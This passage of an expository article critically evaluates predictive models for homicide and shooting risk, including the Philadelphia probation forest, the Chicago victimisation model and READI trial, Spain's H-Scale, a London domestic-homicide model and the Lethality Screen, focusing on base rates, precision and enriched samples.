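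The remedy is to split the data first and resample only the training part. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves once as the test set, resampling has to be done separately in each round. Settings, such as how many synthetic positives to create, also have to be chosen without the test data. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor chose the settings that gave the best results on the test data, as some earlier studies had done, all four SMOTE-type methods clearly beat training on the original data. When they chose the settings on separate validation data, the advantage disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost. This may help explain why, in Intharah and colleagues' review, new methods beat SMOTE in 79 percent of the decided comparisons in the papers that proposed them, while independent studies found much smaller gains.

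### Balanced test data

Even without copies, a test set with equal numbers of killers and non-killers gives a false picture of how a model would perform. Undersampling or oversampling before the split has this effect. On such a test set, the example model's precision would be 94 percent instead of 1.6 percent. Training on balanced data, as the developers of a West Midlands Police model tried with a half-and-half mix, does not cause this error if the test data have the real base rate.

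A reader can partly correct such results by recalculating precision from the reported recall and false positive rate and the real base rate. This works only if the study measured the false positive rate accurately, and a balanced test set rarely contains enough negatives for that. Suppose a model flags all 100 killers in a balanced test and none of the 100 non-killers. A model with an actual false positive rate of 2.9 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms among 100 non-killers. In the population of 100,000, that rate would produce about 2,900 false alarms, and precision would be 3.3 percent.

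To show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a researcher would need to test the model on about 3,000 non-killers and get no false positives. Even if a homicide model makes no errors on an enriched sample, the number of non-killers in that sample therefore limits how low a false positive rate the study can establish.

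## Forecasts tested on whole populations in Philadelphia and Chicago

The Philadelphia and Chicago studies tested their models on whole populations, which gave them enough negatives to measure false positive rates far below 1 percent. The Philadelphia test data include 32,845 people whom prosecutors did not charge with homicide or attempted homicide, and the Chicago test data include 324,354 people who did not suffer a gunshot wound. Both data sets also keep the real base rate, so the precision needs no correction.

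### The Philadelphia test

Berk and colleagues collected the records of more than 66,000 people who began probation or parole between January 2002 and June 2004. The department wanted a forecast on the day each person arrived, so the researchers used only what staff already knew by then, such as age, earlier convictions and home neighbourhood. They trained their model on 30,000 randomly chosen cases and kept the rest for testing.

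The model was a random forest, which forecasts whatever most of its trees vote for. Using stratified sampling, the researchers adjusted the numbers of charged and uncharged people in each tree's sample by trial and error until the forest made about ten false alarms for every miss. On the test data it gave these results:

| | Charged within two years | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
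| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The forest was 92.8 percent accurate, while flagging nobody would have been 99.0 percent accurate. Its recall was 43 percent and its false positive rate was 6.7 percent. Its precision was 6.3 percent, or about 15 false alarms for every hit. Since 1.04 percent of the people in the test were charged, the group it flagged contained about six times as many people who were charged as a random group of the same size would have.

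Berk and colleagues call the improvement eightfold. They calculated it from the training data, forecasting each person's outcome with only the trees that had not been trained on that person's record. The forest flagged 1,901 people, of whom prosecutors charged 137. That is a precision of 7.2 percent, or 6.7 times the base rate of 1.07 percent. Getting eight requires rounding the precision up to 8 percent and the base rate down to 1 percent. The further drop from 6.7 to 6 in the test data is small enough to be due to chance.

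The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of positives, so chance matters even in a test of this size. With 345 people charged, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 37 to 48 percent. The test also gives little evidence of how well the forest would forecast in later years, because both halves of the data came from the same 30 months. A random split can also put two people charged over the same shooting on opposite sides, which makes the test slightly easier than real use.

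The 43 percent recall applies only to the department's clients, who made up about 22 percent of the city's murder arrestees in 2006. A model that identified 43 percent of those clients would have flagged roughly a tenth of all the city's murder arrestees that year. This estimate is rough because the model also counted attempted homicide and made forecasts only when supervision began.

### Was the comparison with regression fair?

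The poor performance of logistic regression was part of the case for the random forest. The regression flagged only two people, one of whom was among the 322 charged in the training data. With the same predictors, the random forest identified 137 of the 322. Berk and colleagues concluded that the regression could not overcome the low base rate.

Berk and colleagues do not state the threshold for the regression, but two flags in 30,000 is what one would expect from the usual 50 percent. The forest had been adjusted to accept many false alarms, so the comparison changed both the method and how readily people were flagged. A fairer test would have flagged the 1,901 people with the highest regression probabilities and counted how many of them prosecutors charged. Berk and colleagues do not report that number, so their figures cannot show how much better the forest ranked people.

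They had good reason to expect some advantage from the forest. When they varied age and held everything else constant, the estimated risk fell steeply between 18 and 30 and then stayed flat. The risk also rose very steeply from no earlier convictions for violence to two, and kept rising strongly up to about 50. A regression that gives age a single coefficient has to fit a straight line to such a curve, but an analyst who sees the bend can add age bands, or a term that lets the slope change at 30. The forest finds such bends without the analyst's help, which is useful, but it is a much smaller advantage than 137 hits against one.

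### What "ten to one" meant

The ratio came from conversations with the probation department's officials. They considered missing a killer very serious. False alarms troubled them much less, because these mainly meant paying for more intensive services, which might be a good idea anyway, and because people flagged as likely killers were also likely to commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

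If that number describes harm, the forest did worse than flagging nobody. Berk and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from their test table. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as ten, the forest's 198 misses and 2,193 false alarms add up to 4,173 units. Flagging nobody would have produced 345 misses, or 3,450 units. Each hit prevents ten units of harm, but the forest raised about 15 false alarms for each hit. The threshold formula gives the same answer, since a ratio of 10 to 1 requires a risk of at least 9.1 percent and only 6.3 percent of the people on the list were charged.

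Berk and colleagues adjusted the ratio of false alarms to misses, which was not what the officials' answer was about. The training data had 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5, which they describe as very close to the target. In the test data the ratio was 11.1. This ratio leaves out the hits, so it cannot show whether a list is useful. Random selection can meet the same target. If the department had flagged 9.5 percent of the test population at random, it would have made about 3,120 false alarms and 312 misses, almost exactly ten to one, and found only 33 of the 345 people.

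The forecast could be defended in two ways. One is to argue that a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the miss is a killing and the false alarm is an unnecessary place in a support programme, but the officials gave a lower figure. The other is to keep the ratio of ten and shorten the list. People could be ranked by the share of trees that voted for a charge, and those with the most votes may well have had a risk above 9.1 percent. Berk and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so their tables don't show how long such a list would be.

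The department's later ratio of 2.6 to 1 is ambiguous in the same way. It implies a threshold of 28 percent if it is a ratio of harms, but no particular threshold if it is a ratio of error counts.

### From the list to the caseload

The department set up a special unit for the people the forest flagged. Its officers had fewer than 20 clients each, compared with 150 to 200 for most officers, and could offer cognitive behavioural therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. The forest flagged 4,241 people in the training and test data combined. If all of them had been under supervision at the same time, the unit would have needed more than 200 officers. At the ordinary caseload, 250 to 330 officers could supervise all 50,000 of the department's clients. Unless the department had reassigned most of its staff, it could have served only part of the list, which is another reason to want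 results for a shorter list.

Berk and colleagues said they had not shown that the services would prevent killings. They proposed a trial that would randomly assign high-risk clients to receive them or not. Some of the first people flagged committed serious crimes before staff could help them, and gunmen killed two parolees and wounded a third. A forecast made on the first day of supervision leaves little time to act if the danger is greatest at the start.

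Philadelphia's judges also asked for the forecasts to help with bail decisions. About 6,000 people in the city were awaiting trial in jail and another 30,000 at liberty. The officials had chosen their ratio for assigning extra services, so it does not apply to decisions about whom to jail. The forest's precision does not apply either, because defendants awaiting trial are a different population with a different base rate.

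### The Chicago forecast

Heller and colleagues split their data by time rather than at random. They built four groups of people, each with its own forecast date, and checked who was shot in the following 18 months. The four 18-month periods did not overlap. They trained the model on the two earliest groups, used the third to choose its settings and tested it on the last, whose period began on 1 April 2018. The model therefore had to forecast a period later than any in its training data, as it would in use.

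Each group contained people with at least one arrest, or at least two reports of being a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. The test group had 327,181 people, of whom 2,827, or 0.86 percent, suffered a gunshot wound in the following 18 months. The researchers derived 1,411 predictors from 12.7 million police records. These covered each person's own history and the arrests and victimisations of people connected to them through earlier incidents, such as being arrested together. The model used boosted trees, as XGBoost does.

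The next table compares the Philadelphia list with two lists from Chicago. The longer Chicago list has 4,244 people to match the number of people shot in the city during the period, including those without a score.

| | Philadelphia list | Chicago, top 500 | Chicago, top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 33,190 | 327,181 | 327,181 |
| Base rate | 1.04% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Share of people flagged | 7.1% | 0.15% | 1.3% |
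| Hits | 147 | 83 | 486 |
| Precision | 6.3% | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| Recall among people tested | 43% | 2.9% | 17.2% |
| False alarms per hit | 14.9 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Accuracy | 92.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Chicago's higher precision does not prove that its model is better, because the model forecast a different event and its lists were much shorter. Philadelphia's list included 7 percent of the people tested, and a ranking that works normally has higher precision in its top 1 percent than in its top 7 percent. Recall tends to rise as a list gets longer, so Philadelphia's recall of 43 percent, compared with 17 percent in Chicago, does not show that the Philadelphia model is better either.

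Accuracy would have ranked both Chicago lists below flagging nobody, and the list that found 486 victims below the one that found 83. Heller and colleagues also avoided ROC AUC, because it covers the whole population, and most people in the Chicago data have a predicted risk close to zero. In their 2022 version, they add that two models can differ in AUC without differing among the people with the highest predicted risk. For the same reason, they chose the model's settings by testing 100 random combinations and keeping the one with the highest precision on a list with as many people as there were victims in the validation data.

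Precision also depends on how long researchers follow people. Among the top 4,244 people in the study by Heller and colleagues, 5.6 percent had been shot after six months, 7.9 percent after 12 months, 11.5 percent after 18 months and 12.0 percent after 24 months. Someone comparing a six-month forecast from one city with an 18-month forecast from another could therefore mistake the effect of a longer follow-up for a better model.

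Within the 18 months, 22 percent of the top 500 people on the list also reported being victims of a serious violent crime, and police arrested 20 percent for committing one. Police arrested 162 of the top 4,244 for a shooting, which was 27 percent of all such arrests in the test group. The model thus found a larger share of people arrested for shootings than of people shot, although it was not trained to do so. This suggests that such a model might help forecast killers, but Heller and colleagues warn against treating the two risks as interchangeable, since most shootings lead to no arrest and nobody knows whether the people who escape arrest resemble those whom police catch.

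### Trees against regression on equal terms

Unlike the Philadelphia study, the Chicago study compared its model with an ordinary linear regression. Heller and colleagues looked at the same number of people from the top of each ranking, then repeated the comparison with only the ten most informative predictors.

| Model | Victims among top 500 | Victims among top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 1,411 predictors | 83 | 486 |
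| Linear regression, 1,411 predictors | 74 | 443 |
| Boosted trees, 10 predictors | 83 | 464 |
| Linear regression, 10 predictors | 63 | 419 |
| Linear regression, 10 predictors and their interactions | 71 | 439 |

On the longer list, the trees found 43 more victims than the regression with the same predictors, an increase of 10 percent. This advantage is worth having if the forecast costs little to run, but it is much smaller than the gap in Philadelphia. Some of it may be chance, because the confidence intervals overlap (444 to 527 victims for the trees and 404 to 484 for the regression). The ten-predictor regression found 45 fewer victims than the trees, and the interactions, which let the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another, made up 20 of that difference. A city that wants a model its staff can explain would lose little by choosing regression.

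The results suggest that most of the gap in Philadelphia came from the threshold, but they cannot prove it because the two studies used different outcomes and Heller and colleagues did not test logistic regression. A regression with 1,411 predictors can also approximate curved relationships in many ways, such as through separate counts of arrests over different periods, whereas Berk and colleagues' regression had about twenty predictors.

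Adding more kinds of information also brought small gains. The full model found 486 victims in its top 4,244 people, compared with 446 for a model that used only a person's own arrests and 338 for one that used only demographic details, including age and police beat. Leaving out everything about a person's associates reduced the full model's total to 483. On the shortest list, of 500 people, the arrests-only model found 88 victims and the full model found 83, a difference well within chance.

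### Victims the model could not score

Of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago, 1,417 had no score, so flagging everyone with a score would have reached only two thirds of the victims. Heller and colleagues show this by reporting recall both as a share of the victims in the test group and as a share of all victims in the city. For the 500 people with the highest scores, recall is 2.9 percent by the first measure and 2.0 percent by the second. For the top 4,244, it is 17.2 and 11.5 percent.

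Widening the test group would not have solved this, because the missing victims were 1,417 people scattered among about 2.4 million residents, or 0.06 percent. Police records contain little or nothing that distinguishes them from their neighbours, so finding them would take other sources, such as hospitals or schools. Most models are evaluated only on the people in their own data, so readers of such studies should ask how many cases occurred among everyone else.

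The missing victims differ from those with a score. The table shows what happens to each group at successive stages, based on counts from an appendix by Heller and colleagues. The third column gives the expected number of victims, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities for everyone in the group.

| Group | Victims in the city | Victims with a score | Victims the model expected | People in the top 4,244 |
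|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men under 23 | 1,097 | 833 | 717 | 2,453 |
| Black men 23 and over | 1,885 | 1,378 | 1,308 | 1,415 |
| Black women | 449 | 227 | 184 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 577 | 312 | 354 | 370 |
| Everyone else | 236 | 77 | 96 | 5 |
| Total | 4,244 | 2,827 | 2,658 | 4,244 |

About three quarters of the Black men who were shot had a score, compared with about half of the Black women and about half of the Hispanic men. Women made up 13 percent of the city's victims, but the list of the 4,244 people with the highest scores included only one woman. A programme that invited everyone on the list would have almost no chance of preventing the shooting of a woman, and the overall recall of 11.5 percent does not show this. Heller and colleagues suggest that shootings by partners may be harder to foresee from police records, but they could not check this because their data do not record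 the circumstances of each shooting.

### Calibration by group

Black residents appear in the test group four times as often as white residents, although each group makes up about a third of the city. If some of that difference comes from heavier policing, police attention could raise Black men's predicted risk above their actual risk. But the model predicted that 2,025 Black men would be shot and 2,211 were, so it understated their risk by about 8 percent. It overstated the risk to Hispanic men, predicting 354 victims when there were 312. Across the whole test group, it predicted 2,658 victims and there were 2,827, a ratio of observed to predicted of 1.06.

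Calibration matters most at the top of the list, where a programme would use the scores. Among the 3,868 Black men in the top 4,244, the average predicted risk was 11.3 percent and 11.7 percent were shot. Among the 370 Hispanic men, the average predicted risk was 10.8 percent and 8.6 percent were shot. The gap for Hispanic men could be chance, because the confidence interval for the share shot, 5.9 to 11.6 percent, includes the prediction. The young Black men who make up most of the list are there because their risk was that high, not because police attention had inflated their scores.

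The argument depends on counting victims equally well in every group. Heller and colleagues first compared Chicago police records with the Gun Violence Archive, an independent count based on police and news sources. The archive recorded 2,906 people shot in 2018 and the police recorded 2,876. In 2019 the figures were 2,641 and 2,639. They also compared the share of recorded shootings that were fatal, which would look unusually high in a city that missed many nonfatal shootings. The share was between 14 and 17 percent in Chicago and 22 percent nationally. Neither check is decisive, because the archive relies partly on the police and gun injuries may be less deadly in some cities than in others, but both suggest that the Chicago police did not miss many shootings.

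A model's predictions can be accurate on average for each group and still be wrong for individuals within it. If police patrol one Black neighbourhood more heavily than another, two men who face the same danger may have different arrest records, and so different scores. The group's average would not reveal this. Heller and colleagues therefore claim only that the model predicts average risk accurately, not that it is fair.

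Leaving out race made little difference to the performance of either city's model. In Philadelphia, removing the information in that variable raised the forecasting error by 2 percent, and Berk and colleagues argued that citizens could reasonably accept that loss to make the forecasts more legitimate. In Chicago, 501 of the 4,244 people ranked highest by a model trained without race were victims, compared with 486 for the model trained with it.

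### Why the Chicago figures changed

Figures for the Chicago model differ because Heller and colleagues have revised the study since it first appeared in June 2022. They reported 64 victims among the top 500 in the September 2022 version and 83 in the July 2024 version.

| | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People shot in the city | 3,381 | 4,244 |
| People shot who had a score | 2,253 | 2,827 |
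| Base rate among people with a score | 0.69% | 0.86% |
| Precision, top 500 | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Break-even cost per person, top 500 | $134,400 | $190,900 |

The two versions cover the same 18 months, but the later one counts about 25 percent more victims. Heller and colleagues do not explain the difference. The later count appears to be correct. The police department reported 5,515 people shot in 2018 and 2019, an average of about 4,140 per 18 months, and the study period included two summers, when shootings peak.

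Precision rose by almost a third, mainly because there were more victims to find and precision rises with the base rate. Precision divided by the base rate hardly moved, so the model had not become much better at ranking people.

The comparison with the whole city moved in the opposite direction. In 2022 the top 500 were shot at 128 times the rate of the average resident, and in 2024 at 106 times. The 2022 figure comes from dividing 12.8 percent by a city rate rounded to 0.1 percent. The unrounded rate of 0.125 percent gives 102 times, so rounding raised the ratio by about a quarter.

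### What a place on the list is worth

Heller and colleagues also worked out how much an agency could spend on each person. Surveys that asked Americans how much they would pay to reduce gun violence imply that each gunshot injury costs society $2.3 million in 2024 dollars. If a programme halved the risk of the top 500, it would prevent about 41 of their 83 shootings. Spread over 500 people, the saving is

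0.166 × 0.5 × $2.3 million = $190,900 per person

A programme that costs less than this would pay for itself. For the 4,200 people with the highest risk, the limit is $133,071. The estimate for the top 500 has grown by more than half since 2022, from $123,500 in an earlier version, partly because of the new count of victims and partly because of inflation.

The calculation is a form of the threshold rule, with money as the unit of harm. Its weakest term is the 0.5, which is an assumption. If a programme reduced the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the limit for the top 500 would fall to about $38,000. The calculation may also understate the benefit, because it counts only shootings of people on the list, not any they might have committed.

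### The READI trial

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of whether a programme can deliver such a reduction. The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, offered men an 18-month job together with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. The researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or not. A model closely related to the Chicago forecast, but trained without race, chose some of the men. Outreach workers at community organisations chose others, and staff in jails, prisons and parole offices chose the rest. The researchers gave no information about the men to the police, who had their own risk list.

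The forecasting succeeded in the trial. The group that received no offer had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men over 20 months, though the human referrals contributed to this figure as well as the model. A trial also needs fewer participants when the base rate is high. Heller and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 680 people to detect a halving of risk if its participants resemble the top 1 percent of their ranking, and 1,092 if they resemble the next 1 percent.

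The results for the programme were less clear. Of the men offered the programme, 55 percent started. The researchers had chosen in advance to judge READI by an index of three measures of serious violence, and after 20 months the index showed no statistically significant change. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65 percent. After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, Bhatt and colleagues put the chance of so large a difference, if the programme had no effect, at 13 percent, which is too high to rule out luck.

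They still estimate that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or 4 to 18 times its cost, which implies that the programme cost about $50,000 per man. At that price, and at $2.3 million per shooting, a programme that halved the risk of being shot would be worth offering to anyone whose risk was above 4.3 percent. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth offering only to people whose risk was above almost 22 percent, which is higher than the average for the top 500 in Chicago. The estimated savings vary widely because they depend heavily on a small number of very costly events.

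The effects were clearest among the men referred by outreach workers, a group the researchers had decided in advance to analyse separately. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and their victimisations by 43 percent, and both results remained significant after adjustment. The men chosen by the model were also at very high risk but responded less. Being at high risk is therefore different from being responsive to help, and the model had been trained to predict only risk.

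The decline came from the outreach workers' referrals whom the model also rated as high risk, so it does not justify replacing the model with outreach workers. Heller and colleagues report that the workers seemed to choose men who were likely to take up the offer, and that most of their referrals did not respond either. Combining the two makes sense because a programme can prevent shootings only among men who are at risk and who turn up. But the finding rests on one part of one subgroup, so it needs a second trial. Heller lists a study of READI's long-term effects on crime and health among current projects.

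### The place forecast reported as 90 percent accurate

In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues published a far better-known Chicago forecast in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a model that predicted crimes a week ahead in squares about 1,000 feet wide. News reports described it as 90 percent accurate, but the figure was the average ROC AUC, about 0.90. This means that the model usually gave a higher score to a week with a crime than to a week without one, not that nine out of ten predicted crimes happened.

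The model forecast broad categories of crime that are much more common than killing. Suppose a homicide forecast for the same squares also reached a ROC AUC of 0.90. Chicago has about 6,300 such squares, or 330,000 square-weeks in a year, and the city's 481 fatal shootings in 2018 could have fallen in at most 0.15 percent of them. If the scores for square-weeks with and without a killing followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of those without one would catch about 57 percent of the killings. Police would receive about 270 correct warnings and 16,400 false ones, or about 60 false warnings for every correct one.

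## Studies built from samples enriched with homicides

Heller and colleagues needed records on 327,181 people to test their forecasts on 2,827 shooting victims. Killings by partners are much rarer. In Spain, men killed fewer than 50 female partners or former partners a year by 2018, or about 0.3 per 100,000 women. Researchers who study such killings therefore usually collect killings that have already happened and compare them with a chosen set of other cases. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design, and the comparison cases are the controls. In the resulting enriched sample, killings may make up a tenth of the cases instead of a few in every 10,000.

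### What carries over from an enriched sample

Recall and the false positive rate are right whatever the ratio of killings to controls, provided the killings in the sample are typical of all killings and the controls are typical of everyone else the model would score. Precision, however, depends on the base rate, which the researcher sets in these samples by choosing how many controls to include.

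A tool with a recall of 84 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent has a precision of 68 percent in a sample with one control for each killing, 34 percent with four controls and 19 percent with nine. In a population where one case in 10,000 ends in a killing, only about one in 4,800 of its flags would be correct.

The odds ratio does carry over, which is why case-control studies usually report it. It divides the odds of a killing among flagged cases by the odds among unflagged ones:

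odds ratio = [r / (1 − r)] / [f / (1 − f)]

Here r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The ratio does not include the base rate, so for this tool it is about 8 even in the population where only one flag in 4,800 is correct.

The results therefore depend on whether the sampled killings and controls are typical. The samples used for the Spanish police's homicide scale and for a model built from London police records do not meet this condition, for different reasons.

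### The Spanish homicide scale

Spain's Interior Ministry set up VioGén, a national system for cases of partner violence against women, in 2007. Police officers answer 35 yes-or-no questions about each reported case, and a formula uses the answers to estimate the risk of further violence. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain*, used the same questions to build a separate score for homicide, the H-Scale.

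The study had usable information on 159 of the 759 women whose partners or former partners killed them between February 2006 and September 2018. Its controls were 2,000 randomly chosen reports from the last quarter of 2016, none of which ended in a death. To find the risk factors, the study compared all 159 killings with 600 of the controls, close to the four-to-one ratio that epidemiologists treat as the useful maximum. The variance of such a comparison is roughly proportional to 1/killings + 1/controls, so with 159 killings, going from 600 controls to an unlimited number would reduce it by only about a fifth.

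Thirteen of the 35 answers were significantly more common among the killings. The H-Scale assigns each of these answers points equal to its odds ratio and adds them up. A man's threat of suicide is worth 8.1 points and his money or work problems 6.3, for a total of 14.4, which is above the high-risk threshold of 12.9. The total ranks cases but is not a probability.

López-Ossorio and colleagues tested the scale on 63 killings and 560 controls, a base rate of 10.1 percent. The table shows the results at two thresholds, with counts calculated from the percentages in the paper.

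| Threshold | Killings flagged | Controls flagged | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 53 of 63 | 221 of 560 | 84% | 60% | 19% |
| High risk only | 30 of 63 | 49 of 560 | 48% | 91% | 38% |

The ROC AUC was 0.80. On the same cases, the existing formula for further violence had an AUC of 0.54, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. That formula was trained on repeated assaults and was almost useless for identifying killings, which supports caution about using common violence as a stand-in for homicide.

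The test was not fully independent, because the 63 killings were among the 159 used to select the thirteen factors and set their points. This probably makes the scale look somewhat better than it is. With only 63 killings, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 73 to 91 percent.

A larger problem is that the killed women and the controls came from different populations. Every control was a woman whose case had reached the police, but only 27.6 percent of the killed women had previously reported the man who killed them. For the others, trained staff filled in the form after the death, using material from official reviews of the killings.

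The odds ratios show signs of this difference. A woman's belief that the man was capable of killing her had an odds ratio of 0.13, so it was much rarer among women who were killed than among the controls. Physical violence had an odds ratio of 0.34. Women often go to the police because a man has beaten them or because they are afraid of him, and the women who were killed could not be asked what they feared, so these ratios are not evidence that fear and beatings protect women. Staff who reviewed a killing may also have learned about money troubles or mental illness that an officer taking a first report would have missed.

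López-Ossorio and colleagues acknowledge that the unreported cases may explain why earlier violence did not predict killing. They see an advantage in the fact that most cases in the sample were not under police protection, because protection can prevent a killing and make a correct forecast look like a false alarm. But the reported recall comes mostly from women whose cases never reached the police, and police cannot use the scale on those women.

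### The London model

The controls in the London study were not typical of ordinary cases either, because the researchers chose them for their severity. Verrey, Ariel and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to forecast domestic homicide via police data*, started with every domestic abuse case in the Metropolitan Police's crime database from 2009 to 2019. They kept only cases of murder, attempted murder, conspiracy to murder, poisoning or intentional grievous bodily harm (deliberately causing very serious injury). Of the 2,500 cases that remained, 237 (9.5 percent) were homicides.

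Verrey and colleagues used thirteen facts about the offence, the offender and the victim in a "super learner", a model that combines the predictions of other models. They trained each of ten algorithms, including logistic regression and random forests, on nine tenths of the cases, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had a prediction. These predictions became the input for a second model, for which they tried the same ten algorithms and kept the best, a decision tree.

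They report a recall of 77.6 percent, a specificity of 64.4 percent and a precision of 18.6 percent, which imply these counts:

| | Homicide | Other grave case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 184 | 805 | 989 |
| Not flagged | 53 | 1,458 | 1,511 |
| Total | 237 | 2,263 | 2,500 |

The model has a false positive rate of 35.6 percent. It is 65.7 percent accurate, while flagging nobody would be 90.5 percent accurate. Verrey and colleagues sensibly did not judge the model by accuracy. They relied mainly on AUC, which they report as 0.71 and call "excellent" by a published scoring guide.

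For all twelve models in their main table, however, the AUC equals the average of recall and specificity, which is balanced accuracy. This happens when a researcher calculates the area from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The ROC curve then has a single point, joined by straight lines to the two corners. The AUC therefore measures performance at one threshold, not how well the model ranks cases. The AUCs might well be higher if calculated from the full range of scores.

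Verrey and colleagues tuned each algorithm for the highest AUC, picked the best of ten second-stage models, and measured performance by cross-validation on the same 2,500 cases. The article mentions no cases held back for a final test, so this tuning and selection may have inflated the results, as Elor and Averbuch-Elor found can happen.

### What a flag would mean in ordinary use

The Metropolitan Police deals with an average of 7,595 domestic abuse offences a month, or about 91,000 a year, and an estimated 25 domestic homicides a year. That is a base rate of about 0.027 percent, compared with 9.5 percent in the sample. If police ran the model on every offence and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 19 of the 25 homicides and 32,400 other offences. Precision would be 0.06 percent, or one homicide in every 1,700 flags, and officers would have to deal with about 89 flagged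 offences a day.

The error rates would probably change, because the controls were attempted murders and very serious assaults, which resemble homicides more than a threat or a slap does. The model might raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary offences. If its false positive rate were ten times lower, precision would be 0.6 percent, or one correct flag in 170. To match the study's precision of 18.6 percent, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

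Recall could change for the opposite reason. Verrey and colleagues point out that their data record cases that were homicides, not cases that later became homicides. The model learned to tell a killing from a grave assault using the record of that same event. A useful forecast would have to start from an earlier incident, when the victim was still alive, and the study does not measure how well the model would do that. Verrey and colleagues conclude that police cannot use the tool until it has been retrained on cases that later led to a homicide. Yet they also write that one in every five cases it flags will result in a domestic homicide, a claim their data cannot support.

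They suggest that police could run the model only on the gravest cases, since there may not be enough staff to review thousands of offences a month. The 2,263 controls amount to about 206 such cases a year, which is manageable. But the base rate would remain 9.5 percent only if about 20 of those cases led to a killing each year. Nearly four fifths of London's domestic homicides would then have to follow a recorded attempted murder or similar offence. In Spain, only about a quarter of the women killed had reported any violence. If one London homicide in ten followed a recorded grave case, the base rate would be 1.2 percent and the precision about 2.6 percent, meaning that about one flag in 38 would be correct.

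Verrey and colleagues also propose adjusting the model to favour precision, which they think could reach 50 percent if police accepted many more misses. That figure would again apply to the enriched sample. If the model performed equally well across all of London's domestic abuse offences, one in 380 of its flags would be correct.

These differences affect what police could afford to do. Verrey and colleagues cite a Home Office estimate that each domestic homicide costs £2.2 million, and argue that preventing even one would be a serious saving. With 32,400 flags in a year, preventing one homicide would pay for about £68 of work on each flag. Even preventing all 19 flagged homicides would pay for only about £1,300 per flag. Verrey and colleagues also warn that officers may trust a computer's judgement over their own, and officers who believe that one flag in five will end in a death have a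 strong reason to trust it.

The Metropolitan Police's data could have supported a better test. Enrichment saves effort when someone has to interview relatives or read case files, but the force already held its domestic abuse records in a database. Researchers could have checked whether the people involved in each recorded offence were later involved in a homicide, as the Philadelphia and Chicago researchers did for their populations. With 25 homicides a year, eleven years of data would contain enough for a useful, if imprecise, estimate of recall.

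### The Danger Assessment and the Lethality Screen

Verrey and colleagues compared their model with two established tools, but there are many others. *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide* (Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues, 2022) found 33 eligible studies of tools meant to identify women at risk of being killed by male partners.

The Danger Assessment is a questionnaire for abused women, originally designed for medical settings. Its developers drew on a multi-site case-control study that identified risk factors such as separation, harassment and access to firearms. The London comparison uses figures from research on a short version for emergency departments, which had a recall of 83 percent, a specificity of 56 percent and a precision of 25 percent. López-Ossorio and colleagues give its recall as 86 percent, with the same specificity.

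The Lethality Screen is an eleven-question version for police officers at the scene of an incident. An officer asks the woman whether the man has ever used or threatened her with a weapon, whether he has threatened to kill her or her children, and whether she thinks he might try to kill her. A "yes" to any of these questions puts her in the high-danger group, as do four "yes" answers to the other eight, which cover matters such as choking, jealousy and recent separation. In the Lethality Assessment Program, the officer then offers to connect her by telephone to a domestic violence counsellor. A woman's fear that the man might kill her is therefore enough to place her in the high-danger group, whereas in the Spanish data the same fear counted heavily towards a lower risk.

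Messing, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Police Departments' Use of the Lethality Assessment Program*, tested the screen in Oklahoma by following women over time. Police referred women to the study after domestic violence incidents. Researchers asked them the screening questions by telephone and interviewed 254 of them again about seven months later. The outcome was near-fatal violence reported by the women themselves, so the data cannot include homicides. Of the 244 women who answered the questions about near-fatal violence, 28 (11.5 percent) reported it.

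| | Near-fatal violence | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 26 | 170 | 196 |
| Not high danger | 2 | 46 | 48 |
| Total | 28 | 216 | 244 |

Recall was 93 percent, specificity 21 percent and precision 13 percent. The screen put four fifths of the women in the high-danger group, so its precision was barely above the base rate. The recall estimate is based on 28 women, with a confidence interval of about 77 to 98 percent. Officers flagged 86 percent of women and the researchers 79 percent, so the screen may be even less selective in practice.

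The screen is meant to avoid misses, even if it raises many false alarms. Messing and colleagues defend this priority, arguing that an unneeded call to a counsellor takes some time but does no harm, whereas a woman who misses the call may lose help that she needs. In the table, compared with offering the call to nobody, the screen adds 26 hits and 170 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as an unneeded call. Compared with offering the call to everyone, it avoids 46 unneeded calls but causes 2 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 23 times as bad. If unneeded calls do almost no harm, as Messing and colleagues believe, police should skip the questions and offer every woman a call, unless there are too few counsellors. *The Lethality Screen* (2017), a journal article on the same validation, advises users to weigh the high recall and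 low specificity before adopting the tool.

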